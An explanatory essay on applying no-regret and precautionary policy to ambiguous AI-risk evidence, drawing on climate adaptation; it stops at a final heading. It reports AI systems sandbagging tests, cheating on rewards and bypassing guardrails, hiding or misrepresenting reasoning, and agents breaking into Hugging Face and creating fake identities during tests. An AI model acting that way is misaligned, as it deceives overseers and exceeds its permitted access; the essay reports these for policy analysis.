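# No-regret and option-preserving policies for acting on ambiguous evidence of AI risk

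## The problem of ambiguous evidence and the idea of no-regret measures

A no-regret policy is worth having however an uncertain risk turns out. An option-preserving policy keeps a later choice available or makes it easier. Both ideas are familiar in climate adaptation, which prepares cities, coasts and water supplies for a climate that nobody can forecast in detail. Governments face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). They have to decide what to require of the companies that build the most capable models before anyone can show how dangerous those models are.

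### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which is the second in a series begun after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and makes no policy recommendations.

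Both sides of the dilemma have concrete examples. Under some current rules, risk-management duties are based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve performance by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A rule that looked sensible when officials drafted it may therefore fail to cover the models it was meant for. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, illustrate the other side. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, even if a dangerous capability comes to light a year after release.

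The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) emphasizes delay more, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decisions that needed it. The panel's 40 members still consider the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Their agreement with Bengio and colleagues is less independent than it looks, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

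### Why the evidence is ambiguous

The simplest reason is that evidence arrives late. Harm has to occur, someone has to notice it, and researchers have to trace it to a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. Researchers have solid empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media, for instance, but rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

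More data does not always resolve the ambiguity. The United Nations panel cites American figures showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show effects close to zero. The panel takes this to mean that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but it gives a labour minister in a third country little guidance.

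Developers also hold much of the relevant information, such as what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests. They have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, such as intellectual property and security. Outsiders can rarely reproduce the work, because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies use internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The law compels some disclosure, but according to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

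Good test scores also don't guarantee that a model will be safe in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed similar. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models that had tested well still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

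Tests can either overstate or understate a model's ability, so a policymaker cannot simply correct for the error. Multiple-choice tests can overstate ability because a model may reach the right option by a shortcut. Other tests understate it because some models can recognise a test and perform worse on it than they would elsewhere. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, noted another cause of understatement in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting of nearly 200 specialists: evaluations run at a fraction of the computing power that models use in real deployment.

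In 2025, for example, several developers tested whether their new models could help people make biological weapons. The tests did not establish whether the models would give a novice meaningful help, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

### Deep uncertainty and the three evidence states

Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) call situations of this kind "deep uncertainty" in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper on infrastructure and climate. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. The idea builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can reliably quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. The yearly number of car accidents in France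 is a risk in Knight's sense, because ample records exist.

Hallegatte and colleagues compare two climate models that disagree about rainfall in Ghana late this century. One projects a 20% increase in annual rainfall and the other a 30% decrease. An engineer who designs for the average of the two is designing for a climate that neither model projects. Counting how many models project each outcome isn't a better way to get probabilities, since all the models draw on the same incomplete knowledge and may share a flaw.

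AI forecasts have a similar spread. The scenarios to 2030 that Bengio and colleagues take from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development range from stagnation to a marked acceleration in capabilities. People also disagree about values, such as how much economic benefit a country should forgo to lower a small chance of catastrophe, and test results will not settle these disagreements.

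A government that must act anyway can at least ask how a measure would fare under each of three evidence states, that is, three things the evidence may later show:

- The risk proves small. The feared harm turns out to be unlikely, or minor, or easy to contain.
- The risk proves grave. Serious harm has occurred, or the evidence that it will occur has become strong.
- There is still no clear answer. Studies conflict, or tests remain open to more than one reading.

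The last of these matters a good deal for policy, though it is easy to leave out because it describes what people know rather than how dangerous the technology is. A measure that makes sense as a two-year stopgap may look poor if the government has to pay for it and defend it for ten years without proof either way.

### Hallegatte's classes of adaptation measure

Climate planners faced this problem early because their decisions last a long time. Dams and reservoirs stay in use for 30 to 200 years, and land-use plans shape a city for more than a century. *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) describes a problem much like the evidence dilemma. A country that plans for 2°C of warming may delay the measures it needs for 4°C until it is too late. If it plans for 4°C, it may overinvest and waste scarce resources.

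Stéphane Hallegatte, the economist who was lead author of both papers, had proposed a way to deal with this problem in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009). He argued that good local forecasts were unlikely to arrive soon, so planners should stop designing for the climate that a single model projects and look for measures that would work across the projections of many models. He examined five classes of such measures.

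No-regret measures yield benefits even if the climate does not change. The standard example is repairing leaks in a water network, which saves water that the utility has already paid to collect and treat. Hallegatte and colleagues say this is almost always a very good investment, regardless of future rainfall.

Reversible and flexible measures limit the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a town must decide whether to allow building on land that a river may flood. Refusing has a known short-term downside, but the town can permit building almost immediately if later evidence shows the land is safe. Removing a finished neighbourhood would be much harder.

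Safety margins are extra capacity bought at the time of construction. Hallegatte (2010), in slides on the same classes, gives Copenhagen's drainage system as the example. A wider pipe adds little to the cost while the trench is open, but enlarging it later means digging up the street again.

Institutional measures, which Hallegatte calls "soft", change how people organise themselves and postpone building physical defences. Insurance and early-warning systems, for example, are alternatives to a sea wall, and their operators can adjust them every year as information comes in. A warning system would probably have saved many lives in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but the affected countries set one up only afterwards.

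Shorter time horizons avoid the need for a long forecast. In a region exposed to hurricanes, builders might put up cheaper houses with a shorter life, so that the replacements can suit the climate when they are built.

The classes overlap, and a measure can change class with its location. Early warning, for example, is both institutional and flexible. A sea wall is the typical "hard" investment that soft measures are meant to replace, but today's storm surges already justify one in many coastal cities, so it is a no-regret measure there. Only no-regret measures bring a gain in every case. The others involve some cost now in exchange for a smaller loss if the forecast is wrong.

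### No-regret, low-regret, option-preserving and robust

These four words stand for different tests, and a measure can pass one while failing another, but policy documents often use them interchangeably.

| Term | Test | Example from climate planning |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Benefits exceed costs in every evidence state | Repairing leaks in a water network |
| Low-regret | Costs little where it proves unneeded, helps much where it is needed | Laying wider drains than present rainfall requires |
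| Option-preserving | Keeps a later choice available or makes it cheaper | Leaving land that may flood unbuilt |
| Robust | Performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none | A small dam combined with forest management |

Writers blur the distinction between no-regret and low-regret options more than any other. Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, a public advisory body, distinguished them clearly in *Degrees of Change*. No-regret options reduce risks that the present climate already poses. Low-regret options may prove unnecessary, but they cost so little that few people would mind much. Defenders of a low-regret measure should therefore admit that it can lose money if the risk proves small.

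An option-preserving measure can still involve a large sacrifice. If a town leaves land undeveloped because it might flood, and it never does, the town has gone without housing for years. Waiting kept open the option to decide later, but the loss grows for as long as the evidence stays unclear.

Robustness usually describes a whole plan. Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate it with an invented river valley where a government wants flood control and irrigation. One plan, a medium-sized dam with no forest management, scores best of three if climate and land use continue as in the past, but under heavier rain and more logging it does damage through erosion, silt and floods. Another plan combines one small dam with ponds, earthworks and extensive forest management. It brings less benefit than the medium-sized dam if past conditions continue, but achieves a fair result in all four of the futures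 considered. A planner who is unsure which future will occur therefore has good reason to prefer it. Formal planning methods extend this comparison to many more futures.

### Why strictly no-regret measures are rare

Money and attention spent on a no-regret measure could always be used elsewhere. *Ensuring sufficient means to adapt to climate change consequences in France* (2022), from the Paris-based climate economics institute I4CE, sets out proposals ready for immediate use that total 2.3 billion euros a year, many of them of the kind people call "no-regret". Economists count whatever that money would have achieved elsewhere as a cost. A scheme that costs 10 million euros and returns 12 million if the risk proves small looks like a no-regret measure until it is compared with a hospital programme that would have returned 15 million for the same outlay.

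Skilled staff are even scarcer in AI policy. According to the United Nations panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical people they need to follow the technology, so an official who spends a month reading company safety reports cannot spend that month testing models. A developer that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. The benefits are poorly known too. Dozens of AI governance instruments are in force around the world, but the panel found that their effects in practice are rarely measured.

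The climate cases suggest that no-regret measures are most likely to be found where harm is already occurring. Repairing leaks is worthwhile because pipes leak now, and coastal walls are worthwhile where storms already do damage. Similarly, an AI measure is most likely to be no-regret when it also reduces a well-documented harm, such as fraud. A measure that only guards against a danger that may never appear can be low-regret at most, and only if its cost is low.

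### Four views on how to act

People who agree that the evidence is ambiguous still disagree about how to act on it. Some argue that binding rules should wait for stronger evidence, because a bad rule is hard to remove and holds back useful products in the meantime. Others would restrict the most dangerous development or release now, because it could cause grave damage that no later rule could undo.

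A more modest programme is to build knowledge and public capacity first, through testing, disclosure and incident reporting. This differs from waiting. Hallegatte and colleagues argue that climate planners cannot expect information to arrive by itself, so when there is too little to make a decision, someone has to draw up a plan to create it.

The remaining view is that governments and companies should agree in advance on the safeguards or limits that will apply if a model shows a specified capability or a specified event occurs. Several AI developers already include such if-then commitments in their published safety frameworks. These commitments depend on reliable tests of whether their conditions have been met, so the argument over public capacity matters to their supporters too.

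## The view that binding rules should wait for stronger evidence

People who want binding AI rules to wait usually still want governments to act in the meantime. They object mainly to rules that would do a lot of harm if they turned out to be wrong, such as limits on developing AI or on releasing open models. They disagree about how much a government may do before the evidence improves and what evidence would be enough to justify binding rules.

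### What supporters would accept now

"Permissionless innovation" gives government the smallest role. Its best-known advocate in AI policy is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes it as a culture in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards. Developers would not need approval before building or releasing a model.

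Bommasani, Arora and fifteen other academics would allow much more in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They published it on 24 September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They argued that the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They warned that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

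They did not define "highly committal", but the rest of the proposal suggests they meant rules that restrict what developers can build or release. They supported transparency requirements for advanced models and thought a registry of capable models might help. They also wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a system for reporting misuse and harm afterwards. These measures gather information and leave developers free to build and release models, so in their view weaker evidence is enough to justify them.

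The proposal also set four milestones:

1. a list of the ways in which AI could cause harm
2. research on how much risk AI adds in each case
3. a list of possible policy responses
4. a blueprint that matches responses to conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm

The blueprint is the most useful of these for a divided government because two officials who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks easier can still agree on what to do if it does. But although Bommasani and colleagues called for a series of meetings, they gave no dates for the milestones and named no body to deliver them.

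### Marginal risk

The second milestone depends on marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues define as the additional risk that AI models pose compared with existing technologies such as internet search engines. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but a search engine finds the same instructions just as easily, the chatbot's marginal risk is low even though the instructions are dangerous.

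Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), centred his case against new rules on this idea in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argued that every new computer system is already subject to policies that governments have developed over decades, and that governments should depart from those policies only once they understand what AI adds. He also argued that earlier alarms had come to little. Many people had called OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. He saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

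Casado cites Bommasani and colleagues in support, but he defines marginal risk more strictly than they do, as a new class of risk that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI made an ordinary kind of fraud a fifth more common, Bommasani and colleagues would count the increase as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because fraud is already illegal. A legislator who promises to act on "marginal risk" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

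Casado's examples also provide little evidence of what a more capable model will do. They show that some people raised false alarms about particular models, which is a good reason to ask for evidence the next time. Fortune (2024) reported his remark that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and should be a voice in the debate without driving it.

### Why not act on the probability of catastrophe?

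Someone who favours early rules might answer that even a 1% chance of a disaster that kills billions would justify strong action without proof. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who was one of the seventeen academics, and Sayash Kapoor reject this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify such a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

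One way to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but there haven't been any. A second is to calculate it from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and the experts disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th percentile estimate among the AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th percentile estimate among the forecasters.

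A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%, and so overstates any risk below that. If true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events their logarithmic scores, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, differ by an amount of order ε, so the average gap across all events is of order ε². Chance variation in an average over N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Detecting the gap requires 1/√N to be smaller than about ε², so N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, another common measure, the number is about a trillion.

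The calculation shows that exaggeration by forecasters would go undetected, but not that they do exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect it, such as that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They place the burden of proof on those who would restrict other people's freedom, because they think a liberal state should not do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who thinks that exposing the public to danger also needs justification will not accept that starting point.

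They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", which is close to the definition of a no-regret measure. But they add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath the essay that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that claim either. The objection is a good one, because deep uncertainty weakens both the case for restriction and any confidence that restriction would backfire.

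Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that policymakers who fail to invest heavily in resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

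### The case against early rules

The general argument for waiting starts from the claim that rules are hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect, so changing course can be difficult and costly. Companies organise their work around a rule, and those that can afford to comply may come to like the protection it gives them against smaller rivals. A legislature that waits can still pass a law next year, an advantage economists call option value. The argument is weaker where the harm is also hard to undo, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

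Early rules are also likely to regulate the wrong things. Bommasani and colleagues noted that American and European policies set thresholds by the amount of computing power used in training, with "no solid evidence behind these numbers". In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system while ignoring whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

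Newsom only partly supported waiting. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, and he openly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he announced that he was working on such an analysis with Fei-Fei Li (another of the seventeen academics) and other experts. His veto is better evidence against that threshold than against early rules in general. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, one possible answer is a law that covers more models.

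The last step is that forgone benefits are real losses. Casado mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computer systems that diagnose better than doctors. If a rule delays such products for a year, people die who would have lived, even though nobody can name them. In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Casado and his colleagues also argue that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open models and pushes builders towards Chinese ones. As investors they have a stake in that claim, but a government would still have to count losses of this kind.

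### Nuclear power and home taping

Nuclear power is the standard example of benefits lost to regulation. Winter and Bullock favour preparing to regulate over a hands-off approach, but they write that overregulation arguably deprived society of cheap, clean electricity, and that air pollution which affordable nuclear power could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Any such estimate depends on how many reactors companies would have built under lighter rules and how much coal those reactors would have replaced, but even a much smaller one would support the point that caution can also cause deaths.

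The example is less informative about when to regulate, because the complaint is that the rules were too strict, and a government can make that mistake early or late. Winter and Bullock also point out that the same science produced nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. Detailed rules on those weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them, but became necessary once someone was. The two sides disagree about whether AI is now more like a nuclear power station or a nuclear bomb.

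The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had the wrong target. Digital tape recorders let people make perfect copies of music at home, which alarmed the recording industry. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) explains the compromise. Congress put a levy on digital recording equipment and distributed the money to creators and other interested parties, and in return consumers could use the equipment for personal purposes. Each machine also had to let its owner copy an original recording but block copies of that copy. Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight.

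Yet Congress had taken its time and gathered evidence. Its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, had studied the subject in detail and, in the autumn of 1988, asked 1,500 members of the public about their taping habits. Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, describes the law as the end of nearly twenty years of dispute among equipment makers, copyright owners, musicians and consumers. Congress had good evidence about how people used tape, but this was little help in predicting that computers would replace it. The case therefore supports the claim that detailed rules for a particular technology age badly, but it gives much less support to the idea that waiting for more evidence solves the problem, because Congress had already waited.

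### Who gathers the evidence?

The main reply to this view is that waiting produces evidence only if someone is required to gather it, and developers have little reason to publish findings that might lead to regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that regulation's first aim should be to help people find and study the risks.

This reply weakens Casado's position more than the academics'. Casado wants to wait until there is a "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk, but he does not say who must produce it or what finding would be enough, so his position can justify waiting indefinitely if the evidence stays unclear. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had asked for transparency and monitoring from the start, and later emphasised this more. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview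 about a follow-up article in the journal *Science*, Bommasani said that policy should help produce evidence faster so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. He acknowledged that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation in other fields. The group now wanted more openness from companies about how they reduce risks, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

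Delaying binding rules does not guarantee that the government will hold back, either. In June 2026 the US government's intervention led the AI developer Anthropic to take down models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the escalation of government intervention. Their complaint is reasonable, but it also shows a problem for permissionless innovation. Officials who become alarmed before the legislature has settled any rules may improvise, and a company may find that harder to plan for than a modest law.

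### Positions since the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Other incidents followed or came to light. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that these events undermine the advice to regulate the use of AI but not its development. The models were not yet public, so a rule about commercial use would not have applied to them.

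The incidents may also meet Casado's test for a marginal risk. His example was the internet worm, a new kind of threat that existing policy did not cover, and agents that break into other companies' systems without instructions look rather similar. A supporter of waiting can still answer that the companies neglected basic security, as many cybersecurity specialists believed. Existing law may be able to deal with negligence. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*, warned that self-serving hype about AI going rogue was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

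Advocates of light regulation have mostly kept their position. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill in Congress as sweeping government control over AI and advanced computing. But some advocates now want legislation of their own. In the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono saw an opportunity for light federal rules that address the main concerns without giving up innovation.

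Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position the most. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they support standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still prefer defences against specific risks to general limits on AI, and they note that the agents in these incidents came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. But they think cyberattacks warrant urgent action, even though nobody can yet be certain that AI will favour the attacker.

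## The view that grave risks justify restriction before proof

Kapoor and Narayanan now accept urgent action on cyberattacks before anyone is certain of the danger. Others apply the same reasoning to the development of the most capable models, and would accept much heavier restrictions. They argue that if a harm is grave and permanent, a government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent it. They usually rely on some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

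### Versions of the precautionary principle

The principle comes mainly from environmental policy. Supporters often cite asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proved a link with lung disease. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

In the mildest version of this view, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls this a truism, though a useful one when companies demand unambiguous evidence of harm. Most people who want to delay binding AI rules could accept it, since it doesn't commit a government to any particular rule.

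A stronger version shifts the burden of proof. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 and declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the proponent only has to meet a set standard, though the requirement is often misread as proving safety with absolute certainty. How restrictive the rule is therefore depends largely on how high the standard is. Shifting the burden also gives a company a reason to study whether its product is safe. If it could sell the product until someone proved harm, it might prefer not to know.

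Under the strictest version of this view, governments should forbid an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Few new technologies could meet that standard. Sunstein takes this version from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who calls it "prohibitory".

The European Union's version is more of a procedure. Officials following the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) begin with the fullest scientific evaluation they can get, then compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting and of not acting. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review as the science develops. Officials may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research, but the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes "the sole possible response".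 EU law already puts the burden of proof on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, and the Commission would extend this to other products only case by case.

Under the EU's version of the precautionary principle, measures are provisional but have no fixed end date. They stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. If the evidence on AI never becomes clear, a restriction could therefore last indefinitely, just as a demand for proof could delay a rule indefinitely.

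### When to plan for the worst case

Philosophers have tried to state when extreme caution is rational. One proposed rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on events, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is better than 5. They would give up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, which is usually foolish.

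The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of forecasts of AI catastrophe removes one argument for restriction, but it also helps to establish one of the conditions for maximin, that nobody can estimate the probabilities. The main disagreement is over the other conditions. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure cancer cares a lot about gains above the minimum, and someone who regards human extinction by AI as science fiction will deny that the threat is realistic.

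### The argument applied to AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The argument for restriction before proof starts from the claim that some harms cannot be undone. Humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or even a war that AI started. It might not survive AI systems that can permanently take power from people and whose goals leave no room for them. If such systems took power, nobody could correct the mistake.

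Supporters of this view also argue that a clear warning may come too late or never. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once. They also expect the hardest control problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

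Delay also makes a later limit harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². But the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, after which developers could match a 10²⁴ run with fewer than 10²² operations and avoid monitoring entirely. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

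If these steps are right, modest measures can fail in the cases where they matter most. A safety report covers the problems a company has noticed, a test reveals only what a model does during the test, and an incident report comes after an incident. All three are useful when danger first appears on a scale that people can survive, but they may be of little use if the first unmistakable sign is a catastrophe.

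The claim about warnings is the most doubtful part. In the summer of 2026, warnings arrived well before any catastrophe. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Supporters of restriction can reply that testers count only the actions they detect, and that a more capable model might hide its actions better. The incidents are good evidence that some warnings come early, but they don't show that every danger will come with a warning.

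### What supporters ask for

Licensing before release is the mildest of the main proposals. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared advanced AI models to aircraft and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards. According to The Decoder, qualified outside testers would examine each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then stop a release or withdraw a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Amodei's essay, cannot block deployment.

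Amodei's argument is only partly precautionary. Anthropic previously backed transparency laws, and he now wants to go beyond them because he thinks "the risks are clearly here". But a licence would still put the burden of proof on the developer of each new model, as EU law does for medicines.

Red lines are limits that no developer may cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that meaningful human control will become increasingly difficult in the coming years, and urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with clear limits and robust enforcement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties under international law, cites a related duty that already exists in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the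 rule of law. This duty does not extend to building more capable models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Requiring scientific consensus is a strict way of shifting the burden of proof to developers. Public support is a separate requirement that even perfect evidence of safety would not satisfy by itself.

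Scher and colleagues describe how such a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and inspects how their owners use them. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

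Many AI industry workers have asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They made the request in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is close to an if-then commitment. They didn't call for a slowdown now, so someone who opposes a moratorium today could sign the statement.

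### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November some employees had gone further. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, but others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

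The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. If that is correct, one of the main sources of early warning is becoming less reliable, which supports the doubtful step in the precautionary argument.

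An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

The report does not establish how dangerous the models are. The sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and outsiders cannot check the internal tests. Still, the sources have unusually good access and work for companies that earn money from new releases. Fortune (2026) had published a similar account in September, according to which "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

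Anthropic's reply also shows that a licence required only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would a rule on commercial use. Such a licence would also not cover the strongest models if they were reserved for internal use, as some staff want.

### Would development move elsewhere?

Critics object that a restriction in one country or company mostly helps its rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a small example. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute in which the company refused to give in on safety grounds, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

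Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a halt must be global, but admit that the political will for one does not exist.

The objection therefore counts heavily against a national moratorium. It has less force against licensing, because a foreign developer that wants to sell in a large market has to meet that market's conditions. But a licence cannot stop the developer from building the model at home or publishing its weights.

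### Danger on both sides

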